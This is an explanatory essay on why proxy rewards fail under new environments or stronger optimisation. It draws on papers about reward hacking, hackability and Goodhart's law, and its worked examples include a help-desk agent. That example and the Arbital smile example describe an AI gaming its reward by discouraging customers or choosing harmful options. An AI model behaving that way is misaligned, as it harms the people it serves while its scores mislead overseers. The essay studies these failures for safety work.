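# Why a proxy reward that works in training can fail in new environments or under stronger optimisation

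## Goals, proxy rewards and the decision to be made

A proxy reward is a score that developers use to train an AI system because they cannot directly score what they want from it. Training raises the score, but how much this advances the developers' goal depends on how well the score tracks that goal. The two can agree on every case in training and still disagree elsewhere. Researchers call the resulting failures reward hacking, specification gaming or reward overoptimisation, among other names. They also use the term Goodhart's law, which is economists' name for a related problem they encountered in the 1970s.

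### A support agent and its reward

Suppose a company uses an AI system on its help desk. The system reads customers' messages, looks up their accounts, sometimes takes an action such as issuing a refund, and writes back. Every case has a ticket, which the system can close. The company wants its customers' problems solved, but tickets are easier to count, so it gives the system a point for each closed ticket that the customer does not reopen within a fixed period.

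The system's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its actions or outputs. In a language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment), the policy is a probability for each possible reply to each possible message, determined by a very large set of adjustable numbers rather than by written rules. The *environment* is whatever the policy acts on, here the customers, their problems, the billing software and the button for reopening a ticket. The *reward* is the number the policy receives after acting, here one point or none. *Training* means letting the policy act, collecting the rewards and changing the adjustable numbers so that replies which earned points become more probable, many thousands of times over. The *optimiser* is whatever searches for high reward. It is usually a training algorithm, but it can also be a procedure that picks the best of several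 finished replies, or a planning program that compares courses of action before taking one.

The *true objective*, or true reward, scores behaviour by what the company wants, which here is whether a reply solved the customer's problem. The *proxy reward* is the score that training uses instead, which here is whether the ticket stayed closed. The two usually agree, because a customer whose problem is solved has little reason to write again. But a ticket also stays closed when the customer gives up, cancels the contract, or believes a confident wrong answer until the period for reopening has run out. The proxy can therefore score a reply that brushes the customer off for good above one that makes real progress but ends by asking for a missing document. The *gap* between the proxy and the true objective consists of all the cases in which they rank two behaviours differently, whether or not those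 cases occurred in training.

The training algorithm makes whatever behaviour preceded a point more likely. The system gets the same point whether the customer is satisfied or discouraged, so none of this requires it to have bad intentions.

### Why designers settle for a proxy

Rewarding solved problems instead of tickets would require someone to ring each customer, or an expert to read each case, and training needs a score for a very large number of replies. Some of the answers would also come late, because a repair can look fine on the day and fail three months later. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), makes a similar point more generally. People's true preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and properties such as truthfulness or safety are hard to define simply enough for a computer to apply.

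That last difficulty would remain even with unlimited money and patience. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply says, roughly, to practise and stop overthinking. Another acknowledges the stress, suggests a single run-through and recommends rest. Most readers can say which they would rather receive, but it is much harder to write a formula that gives the better reply a higher number for this message and every other message a user might send.

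Developers first train a system to imitate transcripts of good human agents, which requires no scores. Lambert explains that imitation trains the model to predict the next fragment of text in settings close to the examples, whereas training on preferences works on whole responses and teaches the model which are better and which to avoid. Lambert also reports that preference training generalises far better across subjects. Developers therefore follow imitation with training on scores, and a score that is practical to compute for every reply is nearly always a proxy.

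### Three kinds of proxy reward

The ticket rule is a *hand-written score*, a formula that a designer writes to turn something the system already records into points. Such rules are easy to write, and anyone can read them and argue about what they omit. But they reward only what the designer wrote, so anything left out does not affect the score.

For conversation and advice, developers mostly moved to a second kind, the *reward model*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the change as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference. An annotator sees two replies to the same message and marks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a separate model to score replies, so that the preferred reply in each pair tends to score higher. A statistical formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into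 the probability that an annotator will prefer one reply to the other. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being preferred. On the usual scale, a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%.

Once trained, the reward model can score replies that no person has read. This makes it useful but also risky, because its scores for new replies are extrapolations from the pairs in its training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used up to 300,000 comparisons, spread over 1,000 prompts, but a language model can produce far more replies than that. The comparisons also reflect the annotators' habits. If annotators tended to approve of an authoritative tone, Wang and colleagues point out, a policy can collect reward for sounding authoritative. Some developers replace the human annotators with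 an AI judge, which makes comparisons cheaper but passes the judge's blind spots on to the reward model.

*Automatic checks* are the third kind. A program runs a model's code against a set of tests, or compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, and returns pass or fail. Lambert calls this training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and describes it as the newest type. Wang and colleagues make a good case that these rewards can be exploited, although people often assume otherwise because the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. A check on the final answer gives the same mark to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess preceded by an invented derivation. On the help desk, a program could confirm without error that a refund had reached the customer's account, but this wouldn't show whether a refund was what the customer needed.

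How a proxy differs from the intended goal depends on the kind of proxy. A hand-written rule may leave out something that matters. A reward model may draw the wrong conclusions from its comparisons, or it may accurately learn the judgements of careless annotators. An automatic check can be accurate but cover too little of the task. Lambert describes the reward signal in training on human preferences as "at best a proxy objective", and that description would also fit hand-written rules and automatic checks.

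### Applying and measuring optimisation pressure

How much a proxy's errors matter depends on *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard and how widely the optimiser searches for high proxy reward. The errors do little harm if nothing searches for them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) names two methods that developers typically use to optimise against a reward model.

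The simpler method is *best-of-n*. The system drafts n replies to the same message, the proxy scores them all, and the customer gets the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change. There is no optimisation pressure when n is one and a good deal when n is a thousand, although the winner is still a reply that the original policy would occasionally have written unaided. The help desk can't rank unsent drafts by whether the ticket stays closed, because the company learns that only after the reply has gone out. It would need a reward model that predicts the outcome from the draft alone, and that model would be a proxy for ticket closure, which is itself a proxy for the company's goal.

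*Reinforcement learning* changes the policy itself, through the loop of acting, scoring and adjusting described above. Developers can run this loop for as long as they are willing to pay for it. Each round starts from the policy the previous round produced, so the changes accumulate, and the system can end up routinely giving replies that the original would almost never have given.

Researchers usually measure how far optimisation has moved a policy by its *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the *reference policy*, which is the policy as it stood before optimisation against the proxy. To calculate this, they take replies written by the optimised policy, work out how many times more probable each one is under the optimised policy than under the reference policy, and average the natural logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero if the policy hasn't changed. If the reference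 policy chose evenly among a thousand replies and the optimised policy chooses evenly among five hundred of them, each of those five hundred is now twice as probable, and the divergence is about 0.7 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the optimised policy always gives the same one of the thousand replies, the divergence is about 6.9 nats.

Developers often use this divergence during training, either by capping it or by subtracting a penalty proportional to it from the reward. It measures how much the policy has changed, not whether the change was an improvement. A policy that has moved two nats towards accurate answers has the same divergence as one that has moved two nats towards flattery. The same divergence also means different things for different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to produce less improvement and less damage per nat than best-of-n.

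*Overoptimisation* is the stage at which more proxy reward brings less true reward. Detecting it requires measuring the true reward, which developers cannot do. Experimenters get round this by using a stronger scoring model, the *gold reward model*, in place of the true objective. The gold model chooses between replies, as human annotators otherwise would, and the experimenters train a proxy on those choices. They can then track both scores as optimisation proceeds. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion adjustable numbers and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. The set-up is artificial, since the gold model is just another model, but it allows measurements that no company could make on its own help desk.

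### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the quantity of money. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had shown the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, which the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 could partly explain. But according to a first-person account reposted on a central banking blog as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

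In a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." This became known as Goodhart's law. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers the following year, identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first paper to refer to it.

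The wording of Goodhart's law that most people now quote, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is not Goodhart's own. The glossary entry in FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* traces it to *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of British universities. Strathern cites Hoskin (1996), who gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*.

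Strathern's version is easier to remember, but Goodhart's is more useful for judging a proxy reward. It concerns an observed relationship between two quantities, which fits good training results because high proxy reward has so far come with good behaviour. It is also more cautious, since "will tend to collapse" allows for targets that keep working. Some do, at least for a while; in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold score rose with optimisation before it fell. Goodhart later described the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis, so it is a reason to check a proxy but not enough on its own to reject one.

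Later writers describe more than one way the collapse can happen. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, model a statistician who fits a prediction formula, of the kind lenders use for credit, to honest historical data and then makes it public. The next group of people adjust their figures at some cost to themselves, with the strongest incentive to adjust the items that carry the most weight. The same formula then gives predictions that are too favourable. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, start from a different situation, in which people use a metric that can improve a system, but use it so heavily that further optimisation does nothing or does harm.

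### The decision

The company with the help desk could face either problem. Its proxy reward, the share of tickets that stay closed, has risen in training. Suppose the replies that staff have read also look fine. One manager proposes extending the system from billing questions to technical faults, with customers who have never used it before. Another would keep the same questions and customers but train the system for ten times as long on the same reward. The company has to judge whether the proxy will still work under either plan.

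A new environment changes only the situations that the system meets, while stronger optimisation changes only the optimiser. A proxy can work under one of these changes and fail under the other, so the two need separate tests.

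## Compare the proxy with the goal

The company can examine its proxy before it changes the customers or the training. It should look for reversals, where the proxy and the true objective rank two policies in opposite orders, because training moves a policy towards whatever scores higher on the proxy.

### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into a definition. Write P(π) for the proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and T(π) for the true reward it earns on average. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

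P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Rewards can be unhackable even if the proxy gives two policies the same score when one is better, because an optimiser that moves only when the score rises won't swap one for the other. The definition doesn't depend on the route training takes, because it is hard to predict what reinforcement learning will find.

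Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at one point. A proxy reward that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable, because no combination of rooms scores higher on the proxy than another while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much to the owner.

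Rounding can cause the same problem. Giving one point per room does no harm if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. Roughly, a designer can leave details out if together they matter no more than any single thing that stays in. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule that a designer could use instead of checking every pair of combinations.

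### Why so few proxies are unhackable

This robot either cleans a room or doesn't, whereas many AI policies involve chance. If the robot can clean each room with any probability, the reward that omits the kitchen becomes hackable too. Always cleaning just the attic earns one point on the proxy and is worth one point to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen, and the bedroom half the time, earns half a point on the proxy but is worth 1.5 points to the owner.

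Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many situations and actions, a proxy is unhackable across the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random) only if it orders them exactly as the true reward does. The result assumes that neither reward is *trivial*, meaning that every policy earns the same amount of it on average.

A policy's *visit frequencies* measure how often it takes each action in each situation, usually with later occasions given less weight. Expected reward is linear in these frequencies because it is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. A policy can therefore be represented as a point in a space with one axis for each combination of situation and action. A reward is a direction in that space, and expected reward rises at a constant rate along it.

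Suppose the house has only an attic and a kitchen. Each policy is then a point in a square, with the probability of cleaning the attic on the horizontal axis and the probability of cleaning the kitchen on the vertical axis. The owner values the rooms equally, so policies of equal true reward lie on lines that slope down at 45 degrees. If the proxy gives two points for the attic and one for the kitchen, its lines of equal reward are steeper.

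The two lines through any policy inside the square cross there and divide the surroundings into four wedges. Both rewards are higher in the wedge above both lines and lower in the wedge below them. In the two narrow wedges between the lines, one reward is higher and the other lower. For example, a robot that cleans each room half the time earns 1.5 points on the proxy and is worth 1. If it switches to cleaning the attic 70% of the time and the kitchen 20%, it earns 1.6 and is worth 0.9.

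The narrow wedges disappear only if the two lines coincide. The two rewards then either increase in the same direction and rank all policies the same way, or increase in opposite directions, which is the worst possible mismatch. With more dimensions, the lines become planes, but the argument is the same.

Considering only good policies doesn't help either, since the wedges surround every interior point at any scale. Skalse and colleagues showed that the result still holds for the set of all policies whose proxy reward is within a fixed margin of the maximum, however small. It also holds for policies that are almost, but not quite, deterministic.

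### Systems with a limited set of policies

If the robot can only clean both rooms, one room or neither, its options are the four corners of the square. The proxy that gives double reward for the attic is then unhackable, because no switch from one option to another raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues gave a proof that any finite set of policies allows such an imperfect but unhackable proxy. Their proof gradually turns the direction of the true reward. With finitely many policies, two of them must tie before they can swap places, and the reward at the first tie is unhackable but not equivalent to the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the visit frequencies of the policies must not all lie on one straight line. This excludes any set of only two policies, since two points always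 lie on a line. A proxy can only rank two policies correctly, reverse them or tie them, and if it ties them it is trivial.

Suppose the help desk must follow a fixed rule that assigns one of twenty approved replies to each of ten ticket types. The number of possible policies is finite, at about ten trillion, so some safe imperfect proxy exists. The theorem doesn't show that ticket closure is one, and the proof builds its proxy from the true reward, which the company cannot write down. A much tighter restriction would be more useful. With five candidate policies, for example, experts could judge all ten pairs and look for any that ticket closure ranks in the opposite order.

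A system that writes its own replies is harder to classify. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible messages, so the policies it can represent don't fill a region of the space of all policies, and the theorem about stochastic policies doesn't strictly cover it. Skalse and colleagues give one example of an infinite policy set of this kind that allows an unhackable proxy and one that doesn't. They still call learned rewards "almost certainly hackable", and that is the sensible presumption. If two small adjustments to the model change the proxy and the true reward in different proportions, some combination of them will raise the proxy and lower the true reward, which is enough to make the proxy hackable.

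### Three sources of mismatch

If the company presumes that a reversal exists, it still has to find it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three ways a proxy can go wrong and illustrates each with a traffic-control system.

The proxy may include the right things but give them the wrong weights. Suppose a city wants short commutes and little acceleration, because acceleration increases carbon emissions. If the reward gives acceleration too little weight, it will favour policies that save a little time but add a lot of emissions. To find such errors, a designer can work out how much of one good the proxy lets the system give up for another, and ask whether the people the system serves would accept that trade. If the help desk paid a bonus for speed, the company would have to work out how many seconds saved earn as much as one closed ticket.

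A proxy may also measure something other than the intended concept, which Pan and colleagues call an ontological error. Congestion could mean long commutes or low average speed, and the two usually go together. But suppose twenty cars are driving at 100 km/h and a car that joins the road would slow everyone to 90. If the controller holds that car on the slip road forever, the average speed of all 21 cars is about 95 km/h, which is better than 90, but one driver never gets home. The designer should name both the concept and the measurement, then look for ways one could change without the other. At the help desk, where the concept is a solved problem and the measurement is a closed ticket, a ticket can close with the problem unsolved because the customer gave up.

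Finally, the proxy may measure the right thing over too narrow a range of places, times or people. If a city monitors speed only on its highways, its traffic controller can push congestion onto local streets. The question to ask is who or what the system could affect without changing the score. For the help desk, this includes customers whose problem returns after the deadline for reopening a ticket, and those who phone instead of reopening it.

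The same questions apply to a reward model, with the annotators' judgements in place of the ticket count. Annotators may give too much weight to an authoritative tone, their approval may be a poor measure of whether a reply helps, and their choice between two replies reflects only what they could see when they made it.

A designer can also be mistaken about the environment. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but who has confused the switches. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor sends the robot to the unsafe state. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward that fits both the supervisor's beliefs and the facts. Their example depends on attaching the reward to pressing a switch, since the robot cannot act once it reaches an end state. A reward for arriving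 in the safe state would still work despite the supervisor's mistake, which is a reason to reward outcomes where possible, instead of the steps a designer expects to produce them.

### Proxies that match the goal exactly

Some proxies match the goal exactly, most clearly when passing the check is all that anyone wants. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. If a mathematician only wants to know that a particular statement has a proof, and has written the statement correctly in the checker's language, then a reward for passing the checker is the true reward.

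A proof checker's verdict no longer matches the mathematician's goal if the mathematician also wants a short proof, or one that explains why the statement is true. The match also fails if the formal statement differs from the intended one, or if the system can exploit a fault in the checker. Tests of computer code seldom match the user's goal as closely, because they usually try a program on a few inputs, while the user cares about all of them.

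A proxy can also use different numbers from the goal and still rank policies the same way. In *potential shaping*, a method from 1999 that Skalse and colleagues use in one of their proofs, the designer assigns a value to each situation and rewards the system for the change in value at every step. Ignoring the discounting of later rewards, a help desk could give three points when a ticket reaches the stage "diagnosed" and take them back when the ticket slips to an earlier stage or ends. The bonuses guide learning but cancel over the life of the ticket, so every policy keeps its original total. If the designer never takes bonuses back, the system may be able to keep collecting them by going round in circles. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the course.

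### Whether hackability is too broad a concept

If nearly every proxy is hackable, the company learns very little from hearing that a particular one is. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement of unhackability "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts reversals that lose almost no true reward, and behaviour that would never arise in training, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change, which would earn little proxy reward but a great deal of true reward.

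If a proxy is hackable, some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but the loss may be small and an optimiser may not find the change. In experiments, hackable proxies often do no visible harm. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated many small artificial environments, drew true rewards and proxies at random, and optimised the proxies with increasing pressure. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, although almost all such proxies would be hackable over the full set of policies. That percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. Pan and colleagues built nine proxies by hand and saw true reward drop under five of them.

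Karwowski and colleagues measure how much two rewards differ by the angle between their directions, after removing any components that cannot affect the ranking of policies. The angle is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies alike. For the robot whose proxy gives double the reward for the attic, the angle is about 18 degrees, and about a tenth of all small changes of policy raise one reward while lowering the other. If the proxy gave ten times the reward for the attic, the share would be more than a fifth. A company could estimate the angle from a sample of expert judgements, but the estimate would be only as accurate as those judgements.

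Laidlaw and colleagues replace the definition instead. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy meets, which excludes rewards nobody would have chosen. They call such a proxy hackable if optimising it leads to less true reward than the reference policy earned. This is closer to what a company would complain about, but whether a proxy is hackable then depends on the policy that optimisation produces. The stricter definition they replace is more practical for checking a proxy beforehand, because a designer can search for reversed pairs without training anything.

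### The philosophical dispute over proxies

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with pursuing a proxy. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes people with rich and subtle values who enter settings that offer simplified, usually numerical versions of those values, such as step counts or citation rates. The simplified versions come to dominate their reasoning. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) takes Nguyen's objection to be that metrics distort people's values, and replies that this cannot be the whole problem. Every proxy leaves something out by definition, but it may still be the best guide available when the real values are too complicated to measure. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes, and calls such cases *proxy failure*. The term comes from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, by John and colleagues.

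In Neth's main example, the value of a state of the world is the sum of its happiness and beauty. Each extra unit of either takes more resources than the last, and the resources available allow at most about 3.3 units of both, or about 4.25 of one and none of the other. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness therefore produces about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This total is well below the 6 units of a world that began with three of each, but slightly above the 4 units of a world that began with two of each.

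The argument against proxies needs two premises. The first, which Neth takes from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), is that maximising a proxy under limited resources drives everything the proxy omits to the lowest possible level. The second is that this is bad. Neth disagrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about why. They rely on a mathematical condition called Compactness. It requires that, for any level of value, the states within the resource limit that reach that level form a closed and bounded set, ignoring any lower limits on the individual goods.

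Neth finds this condition too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the omitted goods can fall far enough. For example, the world that began with two units of each good satisfies the condition and still ends up better off. Neth also finds it too strong, because it excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though a proxy can do damage in those cases.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state contains more than the minimum of at least one good the proxy omits. Maximising the proxy then fails to reach the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted good is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that good at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then leads to a worse outcome than doing nothing. The world with three units of each good meets Actual Balance, but the world with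 two of each doesn't.

Minimal Balance can fail even for a hackable proxy. In another of Neth's examples, two goods cost the same, but one is worth twice as much as the other, and the proxy counts only the more valuable one. Five units of the less valuable good are worth more than one unit of the more valuable good but score lower on the proxy. This reversal makes the proxy hackable, yet spending the whole budget on the more valuable good maximises both the proxy and the true objective.

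Neth's conditions are a better guide than distortion alone, because a company can try to check them. The help desk's proxy omits the accuracy of advice. Actual Balance holds if the company would prefer its present service to one with the least accurate advice possible, however many tickets that service closed. If the rest of the model also fits, maximising ticket closure would leave the company worse off than it is now. But Neth's results cover only the end point of maximisation, so the company can't use them to estimate how much it could optimise before the service began to get worse.

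## Read what the training results show

The company's training results show that ticket closure rose and the replies staff read looked fine. Both findings reflect the replies the system gave in training, weighted by how often it gave them. A reply it almost never wrote therefore had almost no effect on either finding, however inaccurately the proxy scored it.

### Agreement depends on what the policy does

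Laidlaw and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of a proxy. Write P and T for the proxy reward and the true reward of a single action, and let the reference policy choose the actions. The correlation between the two rewards is

r = E[(P − average P)/σ(P) × (T − average T)/σ(T)],

where E is the average over everything the reference policy does and σ is a standard deviation. A proxy qualifies if r is above zero. Because the average weights each action by how often the reference policy takes it, P and T can differ by any amount on an action the policy never takes without changing r.

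Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose proxies in much this way, by imagining typical behaviour and finding a score that tracks the goal on it. Human drivers hardly ever wait on a slip road forever, so the case in which average speed misleads the traffic controller barely affects the correlation between speed and short commutes. Similarly, if a reward model trained on one policy's replies has learned well, its scores should correlate with the true reward on further replies from that policy, but this correlation is not guaranteed to hold for another policy's replies.

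*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition. In practice, the designer has to assume or estimate r. The company could ask experts to score a sample of replies, but if the current system wrote those replies, the estimate covers only the kinds of replies it tends to write.

### A support agent with four plans

Suppose the support agent has only four plans for any ticket. A reward model scores each plan by how likely the ticket is to stay closed, and an expert scores it by its value to the company. The numbers are invented.

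| Plan | Proxy value | True value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the message | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Send a stock answer | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Work out a careful fix | 8 | 8 | 0.199 |
| Discourage the customer from replying | 10 | −4 | 0.001 |

The proxy and true scores agree on every type of reply except the discouraging one, which scores highest on the proxy and lowest on the true objective. The agent writes this kind of reply about once in a thousand drafts.

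The average proxy value is 0.5 × 5 + 0.199 × 8 + 0.001 × 10 = 4.102, and the average true value is 0.5 × 5 + 0.199 × 8 − 0.001 × 4 = 4.088. The average of their product is 0.5 × 25 + 0.199 × 64 − 0.001 × 40 = 25.196, so the covariance is 25.196 − 4.102 × 4.088 = 8.427. The same method gives variances of 8.510 for the proxy and 8.540 for the true value. Dividing the covariance by the square root of 8.510 × 8.540 gives a correlation of 0.99 between the proxy and the true value.

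Without the discouraging reply, the correlation would be exactly 1, so the agent's worst plan lowers it by only about 0.01. If that plan were ten times as harmful, with a true value of −40, the correlation would still be 0.87. Reading drafts doesn't reveal much more. A reviewer who reads 500 random drafts has a 61% chance of seeing no discouraging reply, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

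### More drafts in the same environment

Now let the company use best-of-n. A discouraging reply has the highest proxy value, so it wins if it turns up even once among the n drafts, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. A careful fix wins if it turns up and no discouraging reply does. That has probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ, because 0.8 is the chance that a single draft is a stock answer or ignores the message. By the same reasoning a stock answer wins with probability 0.8ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ. The expected true value is therefore

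8(0.999ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ) + 5(0.8ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ) − 4(1 − 0.999ⁿ).

With four drafts, the sum is 8 × 0.5864 + 5 × 0.4015 − 4 × 0.0040 = 6.68. With a thousand drafts, a stock answer has almost no chance of winning, and the sum is 8 × 0.3677 − 4 × 0.6323 = 0.41.

| Drafts (n) | Chance that the discouraging reply wins | Expected proxy value | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.10 | 4.09 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 6.74 | 6.68 |
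| 16 | 1.6% | 7.95 | 7.72 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.26 | 0.41 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 9.99 | −3.92 |

The true value peaks at about 18 drafts. Up to 16, the method does what the company wants and the two scores rise almost together, so a manager who looked only at those rows might well conclude that more drafts would be better still. Beyond about 400, the company would do better to send the agent's first draft. The customers, their questions and the agent's habits are the same in every row.

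In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) constructs a similar case for reinforcement learning. The main text calls it a two-point example, but the version in the appendix has three outputs. Each output has a true acceptability, which is the probability that the user finds it acceptable, and a reward that gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature. Two common outputs, with probability 0.49 each, have acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and rewards of 0.62 and 0.48. A rare output, with probability 0.02, has an acceptability of only 0.4, but its high score on the irrelevant feature raises its reward to 0.64. The correlation between reward and acceptability is 0.88.

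Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, run to its optimum, multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. Average acceptability starts at 0.743 and is about 0.86 when λ is 0.04. It drops below its starting value only when λ is under about 0.008, then falls towards 0.4 as λ approaches zero and the rare output comes to dominate. The rare output's reward is just 0.02 higher than that of the best common one, so this lead has little effect until λ is very small. A narrow lead can therefore go unnoticed through a long stretch of successful reinforcement learning. Best-of-n, by contrast, responds only to the order of the scores, not the gaps between them.

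Both examples are constructed to fail, so they show that a proxy can fail despite a high correlation, but not how often this happens. Laidlaw and colleagues did observe correlations breaking down in agents they trained.

### The same number of drafts in a new environment

With 16 drafts again, the company might extend the agent to technical faults, where it has the answer less often. Each plan keeps its two values, but the probabilities become 0.3 for ignoring the message, 0.4 for a stock answer, 0.1 for a careful fix and 0.2 for a discouraging reply.

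The chance that at least one of the 16 drafts is discouraging is now 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97.2%. A careful fix wins 2.5% of the time and a stock answer 0.3%. The expected true value is 8 × 0.0248 + 5 × 0.0033 − 4 × 0.9719 = −3.67, compared with 7.72 on billing questions.

Even without selection, a single draft is worth only 2.00 in the new environment, compared with 4.09 before. Selection lowers the true value further, to 1.76 when the company sends the better-scoring of just two drafts. The correlation of 0.99 between the scores on billing questions gives no sign of this problem, but a company that recalculated it for technical faults would have had a warning, because it falls to −0.08.

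If the proxy is corrected to score the discouraging reply at its true value of −4, a careful fix wins whenever the drafts include one. On technical faults with 16 drafts, the chance of that is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81.5%, and a stock answer wins nearly all the rest of the time. The expected true value is 8 × 0.8147 + 5 × 0.1853 = 7.44. On billing questions with 5,000 drafts, the drafts are almost certain to include a careful fix, so the expected true value is 8.00.

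| | Original proxy | Corrected proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Billing questions, 16 drafts | 7.72 | 7.91 |
| Technical faults, 16 drafts | −3.67 | 7.44 |
| Billing questions, 5,000 drafts | −3.92 | 8.00 |

With the corrected proxy, performance still drops after the move to technical faults, because careful fixes are rarer there. This is an ordinary loss of skill that more drafts would make up for, whereas more drafts would make performance worse with the original proxy.

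Stronger optimisation leads to the same failure with the same customers, so the change of environment is not the sole cause. Neither a new environment nor stronger optimisation does this harm once the proxy ranks the discouraging reply correctly. The arithmetic stays the same if we also call the optimised agent's new mix of replies a distribution shift.

The gap did almost no harm until something exposed it. The company could keep the original proxy and stay safe by having the agent answer only billing questions and choose from only a few drafts. But it would have to keep both limits for as long as it used the agent, and each manager proposes dropping one. Closing the gap would remove the need for the limits, but a real company can seldom close it completely, because it would have to score every plan correctly, including plans nobody has thought of.

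### When a system gains new options

The discouraging reply was available to the support agent from the start. A system can also gain options it never had in training, by becoming more capable or being given new tools. *Context disaster*, a page on Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), makes the general argument that the option scoring highest on a criterion can be good when there are few options to choose from and bad when there are many.

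The page illustrates this with a system built to make people smile. While it is weak, it can make them smile only by doing its work well. Once it controls a robot, it can tickle them. A much more capable version could give them heroin. At every stage, the system chooses whatever scores highest on the same criterion.

To state this formally, let Π₁ be the set of policies the system can find now and Π₂ the wider set it can find later. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies with the highest expected proxy reward in each set. Set the scale of true reward so that zero is the value of not running the system at all. The problem occurs when

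T(π₁) > 0 and T(π₂) < 0.

Arbital describes this for a system with its own utility function, which takes the place of the proxy reward. The full version also specifies that both the programmers and the system expect a good outcome from π₁, and that by the time the system chooses π₂, it expects an outcome people would consider bad.

If Π₂ includes every plan in Π₁, the highest available proxy reward cannot fall when the choice widens from Π₁ to Π₂, because the best plan from Π₁ is still available. The true reward of the chosen plan can fall, however. With only the first three plans, the support agent's best choice by the proxy is a careful fix, which has a true reward of 8. When the discouraging reply is added, the best choice by the proxy has a true reward of −4. Drawing more drafts has a similar but more gradual effect, since an agent that writes only four drafts will rarely produce an option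 that turns up once in a thousand.

This shows only that a wider choice can turn a good result into a bad one. Arbital gives a reason to expect that it will. Choosing the highest score favours options whose scores are too high, and a larger set is likely to contain worse overestimates. That seems right as a presumption, but it fails when the option that scores highest on the proxy is also the best on the true objective, which can happen even with a hackable proxy.

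According to the page, a good development record can also be misleading, because programmers usually patch the bad behaviour they see. Patching improves the record, but the tendency behind the behaviour may remain and cause other bad behaviour when the system has more options. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence if it took many patches than if it took none.

### Can careful testing catch the problem?

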